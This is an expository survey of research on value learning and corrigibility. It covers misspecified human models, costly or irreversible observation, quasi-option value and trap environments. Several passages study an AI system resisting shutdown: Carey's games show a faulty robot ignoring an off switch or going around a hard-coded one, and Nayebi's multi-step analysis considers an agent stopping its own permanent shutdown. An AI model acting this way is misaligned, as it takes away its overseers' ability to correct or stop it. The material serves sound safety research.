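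The assistant therefore waits no matter how certain it is about what the user wants. Nayebi notes that this holds even when humans make errors, and regardless of what the human and the assistant each know. So his assistant also waits in the cases where Garber and colleagues found that the best plan was to bypass the user. The drawback is that it obeys mistaken orders even when they make the user worse off.

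Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the standard criteria for corrigibility and still do harm on average. To guarantee that people are no worse off with the agent than without it, he assumes that the human is vigilant, meaning she switches it off whenever she has reason to expect its action to be worse than shutdown. He also assumes that shutdown is not harmful on average.

A real assistant would have to learn the five scores from data, and errors in them weaken the guarantee. Suppose the assistant uses the weights above and plans perfectly, and its learned total is never off by more than 0.05 on a scale that runs to 20. Nayebi's formula then gives an upper bound of 47% on the probability that it fails to wait, lies or does something irreversible. The true probability may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Nayebi describes the remaining task as the ordinary machine-learning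 problem of estimating the scores accurately. This may be easier than specifying everything people value, at least for deference, since it is fairly easy to check whether an assistant waited. Truthfulness and irreversible effects are harder to judge.

The guarantee is weakest for agents that plan ahead. An assistant that adds up its scores over time might act without permission once if that lets it collect more points later, for example by stopping someone from switching it off permanently. Nayebi's multi-step theorem rules this out by requiring the gaps between the weights to outweigh anything the agent could gain later. He suggests wider gaps for agents that look further ahead, but wider gaps also increase the total the agent can gain later. His definitions imply that no choice of weights satisfies the condition unless the agent values a reward one step away at less than 1/11 of an immediate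 one. An agent that discounts the future this steeply hardly plans at all. A more far-sighted assistant might still defer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

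## What happens if the prior or the model of human behaviour is wrong?

Bayes' rule ranks an agent's hypotheses against one another, but it doesn't test whether any of them is true. An agent with a wrong model of human behaviour can therefore watch a person for years and only become more confident in the wrong utility function, which leaves it with less reason to ask the person what they want.

### Evidence that strengthens a false belief

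Suppose an assistant watches a user order lunch so that it can later order for her. She wants either dish A or dish B. The assistant's prior gives each dish a 50% chance, and its model of human behaviour is that people choose what they want 90% of the time. The user wants B, but she picks A out of habit 70% of the time.

Each time she picks A, the assistant multiplies its odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each time she picks B, it divides them by 9. After ten lunches, the odds in favour of A are

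9⁷ / 9³ = 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1

If the right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, a perfectly reliable answer from her was worth 0.5 to the assistant at the start. By its own calculation, the same answer is now worth about 0.00015, although asking would actually raise its payoff from 0 to 1. If it assumes that her answers, like her choices, are right only 90% of the time, a single answer is worth nothing, because hearing "B" would only reduce the odds in favour of A to 729 to 1, and it would still order A. She would have to say "B" five times in a row before it ordered B.

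More lunches make this worse. After 100 lunches with the same habit, the odds are about 10³⁸ to 1 in favour of "she wants A". In general, the posterior settles on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to what the agent sees, which may be false. Here, "she wants A" predicts that she will pick A 90% of the time, and "she wants B" predicts 10%. She actually picks A 70% of the time, which is closer to 90%.

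### An error that removes the reason to shut down

The assistant in this example has the wrong human model, but an error in the reward function can do similar damage even when the agent's uncertainty about the person's preferences is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) starts from Milli and colleagues' model of a robot that decides whether to follow a human's orders. It adds an off state, which the robot can enter only from certain "button states", and a chance, unknown to the robot, that the designers gave it the wrong formula for turning the human's preferences θ into reward.

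In his games, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. In 10% of games, the robot's formula has a sign error and gives 2 + 52θ, so it values the risky path at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human recommends. In half of those games, or 5% of the total, θ = 1 and the human gets −50, which contributes −2.5 to her expected payoff. No outcome is worth more than 2, so her expected payoff is negative however well she plays.

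Carey then tries several remedies. The table shows what the faulty robot does when θ = 1 and the human wants to stop it.

| What the designers add | What the faulty robot does | Expected payoff the human can get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Takes the risky path | Negative |
| An off switch on the risky path | Ignores the order to shut down | Negative |
| The same switch, with obedience to it hard-coded | Shuts down | 0.9 or more |
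| The hard-coded switch, but with a way around it | Goes around it | Negative |
| A large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, and so does a robot with the right formula | 0 |
| The reward it would have expected from carrying on, when going around the switch costs a little | Shuts down | 0.9 or more |
| The same reward, when going around the switch gains a little | Goes around it | Negative |

The human gets 0.9 by recommending the safe path and ordering a shutdown if the robot takes the other one. The last two rows use a simple version of the compensation that Armstrong proposed for changes of goal. Whether this compensation works depends on a trivial gain or loss, such as the robot's gain from reusing the parts of its off switch.

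The second row contradicts the hope behind the off-switch game. The robot still learns something about θ from an order to shut down. But the faulty robot prefers to carry on whether θ is 0 or 1, so this information can't change its decision and has no value to it.

A designer could fix the particular error Carey describes by making the robot unsure about the sign of the formula as well, so that the human's orders would be evidence about that too. Carey replies that designers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. He adds that an error in the prior would cause the same problems, and that a wrong discount rate would cause related ones. He chose the 10% and the loss of 50 for illustration, so his games show that a small error can have this effect, but not how often it would.

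### Can the agent learn the human model as well?

The assistant that watches lunches could avoid false confidence by not assuming a fixed figure of 90%, but it might then learn nothing about the user's preference from what she orders. Suppose it thinks that she picks the dish she wants with some unknown probability *r*, and tries to learn *r* together with her preference. A user who wants A and has *r* = 0.7 picks A exactly as often as a user who wants B and has *r* = 0.3. If the assistant finds these two cases equally plausible at the start, it will still find them equally plausible after a thousand lunches, which gives it a reason to ask her again.

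*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, shows how general this problem is. They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. Since many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour, an obvious idea is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a combination. Three absurd accounts of a person turn out to be among the simplest:

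- She wants nothing, and would act as she does whatever she wanted.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and does it perfectly.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks the worst option.

A program that already describes a person's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to state any of several explanations for it. Adding two minus signs to a sensible account of what she wants and where she goes wrong produces an account in which she wants the opposite and plans against her own goals. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's preferences from their opposites.

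They argue that the sensible account is itself long because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, people who have just thought about the last digits of their social security number will pay more or less for goods depending on those digits, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the results about simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language, but the basic ambiguity doesn't depend on either.

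Watching the person in more situations removes some of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found, but it doesn't separate her preferences from her biases, because she has the same biases in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that any policy an agent follows has at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function the agent can't rule out.

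To break the tie, designers need what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. These are claims about what people probably want, or about what counts as roughly rational, and no observation can supply them. Noisy rationality is one such claim, and it rules out the mirror image. In the lunch example, the designers could require *r* to be above 0.5, but the assistant would then conclude from the user's habit that she wants A.

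People constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Designers could try to copy those assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even people's reports of their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

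### How much does a slightly wrong human model matter?

No designer will model human behaviour perfectly, so a value learner is useful only if a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct result. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study a robot with unlimited data. The robot infers a reward function that, according to its model, would produce exactly the behaviour it sees, and they examine whether that function has the same best policies as the true one.

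A model that says people are perfectly rational tolerates no errors in how it describes their behaviour, while the noisily rational model tolerates many. With the noisily rational model, the robot learns the right best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. An assistant that expects a user to pick the dish she wants 90% of the time is therefore not misled if she picks it only 60% of the time, but the user with the habit can still mislead it. If the robot also has to rank inferior policies correctly, it can safely be wrong only about how noisy the person is.

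Neither model is robust to an error in the *discount rate*, which is how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. Suppose a robot assumes that the rate is 0.9. A reward function could then include a bonus of 900 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. These cancel, since 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the robot can't tell from the person's behaviour whether the reward function includes them. But if the person's rate is 0.91, the penalty is worth 910, and each visit to the room has a net reward of −10. With a larger bonus and penalty, the same small difference between the rates could make the loss arbitrarily large.

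A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same way. Skalse and Abate prove that if the robot is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about how actions change the world, nothing guarantees that the error will be less than 0.5, which they describe as very large. If the person's behaviour differs slightly from what the noisily rational model predicts, no bound below 1 can be guaranteed.

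These theorems concern the worst case. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, find a bad worst case too, but they think it is unlikely to arise. They show that when actions are continuous, a human model can be as close to the truth as one likes and still lead to a huge error. To prove it, however, they have to invent a person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions in the robot's data. Under a condition that excludes such people, they prove that

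average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/*c*) × error in the human model

Here the error in the human model is the divergence between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the robot would predict from her true preferences. The constant *c* measures how strongly her behaviour depends on her preferences. Roughly, the condition is that once an action becomes less attractive as a preference gets stronger, it can't become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

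Hong and colleagues also tested the idea in simulations. In small grids with lava, a simulated person who was short-sighted, or who underestimated how often she would slip, chose between a nearby reward and a more distant goal. The robot tried to infer how much the goal was worth to her. In the game *Lunar Lander*, it tried to infer where the player wanted to land. For one version of the game, the researchers recorded ten people, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. The researchers then changed the robot's model of the player step by step, from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The robot's inferences became more accurate as the model improved, and small errors in the model never led to terrible inferences.

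This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number in each experiment, while Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function. They also point out that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between parameters, and that two reward functions with similar parameters can still rank policies in opposite ways. Designers can exclude many of the bad cases by giving the robot a shorter list of candidate reward functions, but a shorter list is more likely to leave out the true one. Hong and colleagues warn that somebody who relies on their bound when its condition fails could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

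Systematic biases can cause large errors even in simple settings. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares a robot that knows which bias a simulated person has with one that always assumes noisy rationality. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases. In one case, a person who could look only a few steps ahead walked to a nearby reward because she didn't see a better one further away. The robot that assumed noisy rationality took this as evidence that she valued the nearby reward nearly as much as the better one.

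A robot can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that thinks she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

The tests covered five kinds of mismatch in four grids, with 24 simulated cases of each kind. Regret here is how much worse the robot did than it would have done with the right set of options, so it is negative when the robot did better.

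| Could the person choose the best option? | The options the robot thinks she had | Mean regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing and some extra | −0.001 |
| No, but the robot thinks so | Too many | 0.23 |
| No, but the robot thinks so | Some missing and some extra | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 for every kind, so most mistakes did no harm. But the largest regret in the last row was 24.7. In the worst cases, the person picked the best of her bad options, which was also the worst of the options the robot thought she had. The robot then concluded that she wanted the opposite of what she really wanted. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options.

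The damage from a wrong reward function also depends on how hard the agent pursues it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback. It splits the learned reward into a part that tracks what people really find acceptable and a spurious part that reflects what they happened to reward in the training data. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ), so the model pursues the learned reward harder when λ is smaller.

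Suppose that before training, a system is equally likely to give either of two answers. People find the first acceptable 80% of the time and the second 40%, so they accept 60% of what the system gives them. The learned reward is wrongly higher for the second answer (0.7) than for the first (0.5). Training on this reward lowers acceptance to 58% with λ = 1 and to 45% with λ = 0.1 (calculated from the formula).

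### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that people reveal more about their preferences when they don't know which option is right. For example, deciding whether to quarantine a traveller who has some symptoms but no test result shows something about how a person weighs freedom against public health. If a perfect test had cleared the traveller, nobody would choose quarantine, so the decision would show nothing about that trade-off.

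In their main model, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Her loss is *c* for an unnecessary treatment and 1 − *c* for a missed heart attack. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*, so an observer can estimate *c* by finding the probability at which she starts to treat. If she starts at 10%, a missed heart attack is nine times as bad to her as an unnecessary treatment. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 370 decisions are enough to estimate *c* to within 0.01 with 95% confidence (calculated from their conditions). If every case is clear-cut, the observer can't reach this precision, however many decisions they see.

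The method can work even when the doctor isn't ideal. For example, she may ignore some of the patient's test results, as long as she uses the best rule based on the rest. Under further conditions, the observer doesn't need to know which results she ignores. But it does need to know how likely a heart attack is given each patient's results. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the doctor prefers right decisions to wrong ones. This assumption is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since it rules out the doctor's mirror image, but few people would dispute it.

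People never get to make choices about most of the things they care about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) notes that he has never had a chance to show that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but other people know it because a scorpion threatens things he obviously values, such as his health. He proposes that an AI should represent why a person values something as well as how much. The value of an outcome is then its value in itself plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things she cares about. For example, if avoiding the flu is worth 100 to her, and she believes a vaccine reduces her risk from 20% to 5%, being vaccinated is worth 15.

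An AI with a model of this kind can distinguish some mistakes from preferences. If a shopper who hates anchovies picks up a tin of them, the AI can infer that he thought the tin contained tuna. De Font-Reaulx also argues that the model would let an AI predict people's attitudes to catastrophes that have never happened, because catastrophes would destroy so much else that people value. This would be very useful, since nobody can safely learn such attitudes by trial and error. But he gives no experimental evidence for his proposal. The AI's inferences also depend on its beliefs about what people value most, so a mistake in those beliefs would affect everything it infers from them.

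### People who do not yet know what they want

So far, the person has always known her own preferences. Suppose instead that a user is choosing a home and doesn't know whether she would be happier with quiet or with company. A cottage is worth 1 to her if she wants quiet and 0 otherwise, and a city flat is the reverse. A house in the suburbs is worth 0.6 either way. If she thinks she is equally likely to want quiet or company, she picks the suburbs. A second user, who knows that she wants some of each, values the cottage and the flat at 0.5 and the suburbs at 0.6, so she also picks the suburbs.

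A robot that sees only this choice can't tell the two users apart, for the same reason that an uncertain agent with nothing left to learn acts on its average utility function. But the first user would gain 0.4 if somebody helped her find out what she wants, while the second already has what she wants. The robot can distinguish them by watching what they do when they have a chance to learn. The first might rent a cottage for a month to try it out, and the second wouldn't bother. The robot can also tell the user what it knows and see whether she changes her mind.

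This is harder if people handle their uncertainty badly, because the robot then has to work out both what they are unsure about and how they mishandle it. People's behaviour also changes as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier methods for modelling imperfect people assume that a person's way of acting stays the same. It studies how to infer a learner's reward function without assuming, as some earlier work did, that the learner is noisily optimal or always chooses what looks best so far. Hong and colleagues included a partly trained player in their *Lunar Lander* simulations and found that the robot's error was smaller when the player was closer to fully trained.

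Better inference doesn't settle which values the AI should serve. de Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help somebody smoke if he values smoking only because he wrongly believes it is harmless. Even with perfect knowledge of his behaviour and beliefs, the AI would still need a rule for choosing between what he wants now and what he would want if he knew smoking was harmful.

### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

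An agent can sometimes discover that its model is wrong by checking how well its best hypothesis predicts what it sees, instead of only comparing hypotheses with one another. In the lunch example, "she wants A" predicts that the user will pick B about once in ten lunches. If so, the chance that she picks B at least three times in ten is about 7%, which isn't very surprising. But the chance that she picks it at least thirty times in a hundred is about 1 in 40 million. After 100 lunches, an assistant that made this check would know that its model was wrong, even though its odds for A had reached 10³⁸ to 1.

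A more flexible model can hide the problem. If the assistant could also adjust how strongly it thinks she prefers A, a mild preference would predict her choices perfectly. Skalse and Abate note that the noisily rational model, with no limits on the reward function, can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of happening. An agent using that model will never treat such behaviour as evidence that the model is wrong. Limiting the reward function makes errors easier to notice, but also makes the model more likely to be wrong.

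Freedman and colleagues suggest a simple check. If the person does something that the robot's model treated as impossible for her, the model is wrong about her options and the robot should fall back on a safe policy. Milli and colleagues tried a similar test, in which a robot follows orders for a while and keeps obeying if its model explains those orders badly. Both methods need a safe fallback and can miss errors.

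Carey describes a robot that passes Milli and colleagues' test and still does harm. The human repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's model of the world treats the two as the same action. Its predictions of her choices therefore seem perfectly accurate to it, and it concludes that its model is sound. When it starts acting for itself, it always performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down when told to.

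Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on as little of the system as possible. He proposes a small module, simple enough for people to verify its code, that can override the agent when somebody orders a shutdown. The agent must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, even if the agent's prior or reward function is wrong. He thinks such a system is feasible, but his games show that ruling out this incentive is much harder than building the module.

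## What changes when observation is costly or cannot be undone?

Good's theorem covers only free evidence that leaves the situation unchanged. Even for an agent with an accurate model of people, evidence about what they want usually isn't free, and it sometimes comes from an action that cannot be undone.

### Watching, asking and trying

Suppose a household assistant is considering taking down the wall between the kitchen and the living room. It can try to find out whether the owner would like that by watching how she lives, asking her, or taking the wall down and seeing how she reacts.

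Watching is slow. She may do nothing informative for months, and if she would have liked the change, she goes without it meanwhile. Watching also intrudes on her, since the assistant may learn most from cameras in rooms where she expects to be alone. And it shows only how she lives with the wall in place.

Asking is faster and can cover a choice she has never faced, but it takes her attention. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Reinforcement Learning* that keeping a person on call to respond without delay is costly in itself, and that an agent that acts much faster than people can't get a response before each act. A question can also affect the person who hears it. An owner who had never thought about the wall may start to find it annoying.

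Trying the change gives the most direct evidence of what she wants, because she reacts to the change itself rather than to a description of it. But if she hates the result, she has to live with it until someone rebuilds the wall, which may not be possible.

### A price for every observation

Krueger and colleagues study an agent that repeatedly picks one of several actions whose average rewards it doesn't know. Every action earns a reward, but the agent sees that reward only if it accepts a deduction *c*. It tries to maximise its total reward minus these deductions. In a clinical trial, for example, the rewards are the patients' outcomes, and measuring them takes expensive tests.

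The best policy is to pay for a while and then stop for good. Suppose the delivery robot has ten parcels for one user, who wants them all at the same address, and a call to her costs 1. A reliable answer gains 0.4 per parcel, so it is worth 4 before the first delivery but only 0.8 before the ninth. If a call isn't worth making now, it won't be worth making later, because the robot will know exactly what it knows now and will have fewer parcels left. (This assumes that what she wants stays fixed and that the robot learns nothing about it for free.)

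The penalty for asking also affects how much doubt the robot leaves unresolved. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that it has the wrong address, a reliable answer is worth 0.05 per parcel. With ten parcels left, the answer is worth 0.5, so the robot won't ask if the penalty is 1. For a single delivery whose failure would lose it 100, it would ask whenever its doubt was above 1%.

Some problems become much harder when each observation carries a penalty. Telling two nearly equal actions apart takes roughly 1/Δ² observations, where Δ is the difference between their average rewards. If the agent sees rewards for free, each try of the worse action loses only Δ, so identifying the better action loses about 1/Δ in total. If each observation carries a fixed penalty *c*, however close the actions are, the total is about *c*/Δ². An agent that doesn't identify the better action may lose Δ on each of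 *n* steps. The worst case is the value of Δ at which the agent loses about as much by identifying the better action as by not doing so. The loss there grows in proportion to *n*^(1/2) when observations are free and *n*^(2/3) when they aren't. Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, the loss is 1,000 with free observations and 10,000 with penalized ones.

Working out the best time to stop observing takes too much computation in practice, and an agent that values observations one at a time again stops too early. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how many observations in a row it would take to bring the second-best action level with the best. The agent pays to observe only if the total price of those observations is less than a constant, chosen by the designer, times the loss it expects from committing now. In simulations with prices of 2 and 50, this rule never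 quite beat its rivals, but its performance depended less on the price than theirs did.

When actions lead from one situation to another, some rewards aren't worth observing at all. A chess player passes through the opening position in every game, so knowing how good it is can't improve her play. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a corridor that forks only at the end, where the agent should observe rewards only in the last two places. Agents that estimated the value of information for each place did better there than agents that observed each place a fixed number of times. But in a plain chain of ten places, the agents that estimated the value of information made too many observations and did worse overall. Learning the layout requires no reward observations, so an agent can also do that first and then choose better which rewards to observe.

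Schulze and Evans (2018) follow up in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* by relating the problem to a kind of planning that treats the agent's beliefs as part of the situation. In other work, the agent incurs a penalty for observing the state of the world, rather than for observing the reward. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) report in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* that an agent that chose when to observe learned about as fast as standard methods and obtained more reward after subtracting the penalties.

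### The value of keeping an option open

In these models, a bad action loses the agent one step's reward, and the agent can act differently on the next step. But if nobody can put the wall back, acting differently later won't undo the loss.

Suppose taking the wall down is worth 10 to the owner if she wants an open room and −12 if she doesn't, while leaving it up is worth 0. The assistant is 60% sure that she wants an open room. It could wait until she has spent a month in a friend's open-plan flat, when she will know for certain, but the delay subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome. Or it could take the wall down now and, if she dislikes the result, put it back for a total loss of 2.

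| What the assistant does | If she wants an open room (60%) | If she doesn't (40%) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it down for good | 10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Waits for a sure answer | 9 | −1 | 5 |
| Tries it, and can put the wall back | 10 | −2 | 5.2 |
| Tries it, but can't put the wall back | 10 | −12 | 1.2 |

An assistant that compares only averages takes the wall down, because doing so averages 1.2 and leaving it up averages 0. Waiting a month looks worse, because an assistant that ignores what it will learn expects to take the wall down anyway, for an average of 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. This calculation leaves out the value of the answer, which is 4.8 because there is a 40% chance that it prevents a loss of 12.

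Economists call the missing amount *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, for decisions about developing land. Henry (1974) considered a ring road that would destroy forests around Paris, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Neither argument assumes that the decision-maker dislikes risk.

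Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe quasi-option value as a tax on immediate development that corrects the choice of someone who ignores future information. In the wall example, the tax is 4.8. They add that it shouldn't be estimated as a separate benefit, because an analysis that allows for later choices already includes it. An agent that plans around what it will learn therefore needs no extra reward for keeping its options open, and adding one would count that value twice.

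The tax still allows irreversible acts. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an act, which one then weighs against the costs as usual. If the loss from delay were more than 4.8, the assistant would do better to take the wall down at once.

Keeping the option open also limits the damage from a bad prior. If only 20% of owners like this one want an open room, taking the wall down permanently is actually worth 2 − 9.6 = −7.6. Waiting is still worth 1, and a reversible trial is worth 0.4.

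The value of the trial depends on whether the assistant is right that it can undo it. If there is a 5% chance that the wall can't be put back, the trial is worth no more than waiting. If being stuck with an open room were worth −1,200 instead of −12, a chance of about 1 in 2,400 would be enough to make the trial no better than waiting. The assistant's knowledge of building then matters as much as its knowledge of what the owner wants.

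Most of this work deals with uncertainty about what a forest or a road will be worth, but *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) deals with uncertainty about future preferences, which is closer to a value learner's position. It finds that the resulting option values can be a powerful reason for conservation and that, under certain conditions, they are equivalent to applying a lower discount rate to future benefits.

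### When the prospect of learning favours acting

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. If information comes only from developing, the case for some development is stronger. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. They think such cases are less common than the opposite, since people can usually study a project's environmental costs without starting it.

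The size of the trial is just as important. Suppose that cutting a hatch in the wall does a tenth of the good or harm of removing it, and that the owner's reaction to the hatch reliably shows whether she wants the rest gone. The hatch is permanent, but cutting it first and removing the rest only if she wants that is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 5.52, more than any option in the table. A small irreversible trial can therefore be better than a large reversible one, if the reaction to the small trial predicts the reaction to the large change.

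Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, examines how expecting to learn more before tomorrow's choice affects today's. If committing today is all or nothing and also settles tomorrow's choice, the prospect of more information can only weaken the case for committing, because someone who has already committed can't use that information. Similarly, in a model where a planner decides how much farmland to turn into highways, the more the planner expects to learn, the less land it is best to pave now.

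With other choices that come in degrees, the effect can go either way. In one of Epstein's examples, a person divides her wealth between three periods and cannot take back what she spends. If she will learn more about the return on her later savings, she has a reason to save more now to take advantage of that news. But the news will also help her manage her savings better, so she can worry less about the future and spend more today. Which reason is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to her. The prospect of news makes her save more if this number is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1.

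The effect can be small. Suppose she doesn't discount the future and her savings from the first period earn nothing, while her savings from the second will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability. The table gives the share of her wealth she saves in the first period, calculated from Epstein's model.

| Relative risk aversion | Saved if she will learn nothing | Saved if she will learn the return in time |
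| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 70.3% |

Economists disagree about how often this matters. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue that later writers mistook sufficient conditions for necessary ones, and that the genuine exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice. In *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005), they still find that the effect fails when people, like the saver in the second row, are unwilling to shift spending between periods.

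For a value learner, the disagreement concerns decisions such as how much of somebody's money to spend this year. A catastrophic act that rules out every later choice is closer to the all-or-nothing case, where Epstein's result is clear. The prospect of learning can't make such an act more attractive, unless the act is the only way to learn.

### Why trial and error fails when there are traps

Sometimes an agent can learn what an action does only by taking it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which an agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which from what it sees beforehand.

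No learning rule solves this. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, and the agent picks the left action with probability *x*. Its expected reward per step is *x* if Heaven is on the left and 1 − *x* if Heaven is on the right. At least one of these is no more than one half, so in at least one of the two cases the agent loses, on average, half or more of the reward it could have had. Its only evidence comes from its first action, by which time it is too late to change the outcome. For much the same reason, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a paper about an idealised general-purpose learner called AIXI, concludes that no universal agent can be sure of approaching the best possible average reward in every environment.

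Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error, for instance because somebody regularly resets it. Plaut and colleagues object that a vehicle can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. Another approach compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent trapped in a disastrous state succeeds if every action there is equally bad. The remaining options are to give the agent enough knowledge in advance or to let it ask a mentor.

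In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show that even this forgiving standard is dangerous. They call an agent *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best it could get from its current position. They prove that if the agent's real environment contains no heaven, meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum, then every event such an agent could cause, including its own destruction, either happens eventually or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to cause.

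The proof relies on environments the agent can't rule out. Suppose the agent has pressed a certain button 50 times and decides never to press it again. In some possible environment, its history would be exactly the same, but a 51st press would bring perfect reward forever. An agent that never presses again would fail in that environment, so an agent with a guarantee for every environment has to press again. The same argument applies after the 51st press, and to every other course of action, so the agent tries everything infinitely often. If each dangerous try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 such tries and 0.004% after 1,000.

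The agent avoids destroying itself only if it loses the ability to take the dangerous action. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, since a capable agent in the real world can nearly always find some way to destroy itself. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

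The theorem doesn't specify how long an agent will survive, and one that rarely takes risks might last a very long time. It also applies only to agents guaranteed to do well in every computable environment, so an agent can avoid the result by giving up that guarantee. For example, AIXI, which maximises expected reward under a prior over environments, may at some point stop exploring.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler agent that can take a safe action worth 1/2 or an unproven one. It starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the unproven action will never yield anything, and a 50% chance that it will yield 1 from some unknown time onwards. Trying it once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never yield anything. Another try is then worth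 less than 0.46, so the agent stays with the safe action and never finds out if it is wrong.

How much such an agent explores depends on its prior, and some priors can make it far too cautious. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a "dogmatic prior", under which any departure from some fixed policy very probably leads to zero reward forever. An agent with this prior follows the policy, however arbitrary, unless it expects very little reward from doing so. If the policy is "never ask the owner anything", the agent won't gather the evidence that could correct its prior. Designers can't avoid the choice of prior by asking for an agent that eventually tries everything, so they have to decide in advance which possibilities the agent may leave untested.

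### When observing does the harm

An agent that never tries anything dangerous can still do damage by watching and asking. For example, a program like the one Chajewska and colleagues built to advise on prenatal testing may ask a pregnant woman to weigh a miscarriage against the birth of a child with Down's syndrome. The question may distress her whatever she answers, and may make her think that her doctor is worried, and it can't be taken back. A program that chooses questions purely by how much they improve its advice will not account for this harm.

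Asking people about a preference can also change it, so their answers may be accurate when given but not describe what they wanted before. To measure this effect, a researcher could question a random half of a group and compare how the two halves later behave. This would show how much the question changes people on average, but not what any particular person would have wanted if they hadn't been asked.

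Some harm from observation appears only later, when people have lost trust or grown tired of being measured. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) examines when an agent should measure if measuring can do delayed harm. An agent that counts only the immediate harm will observe too much. In the wall example, waiting for a sure answer was worth 5. If getting that answer required a study with a 5% chance of lasting harm worth −100, the expected harm would cancel the gain.

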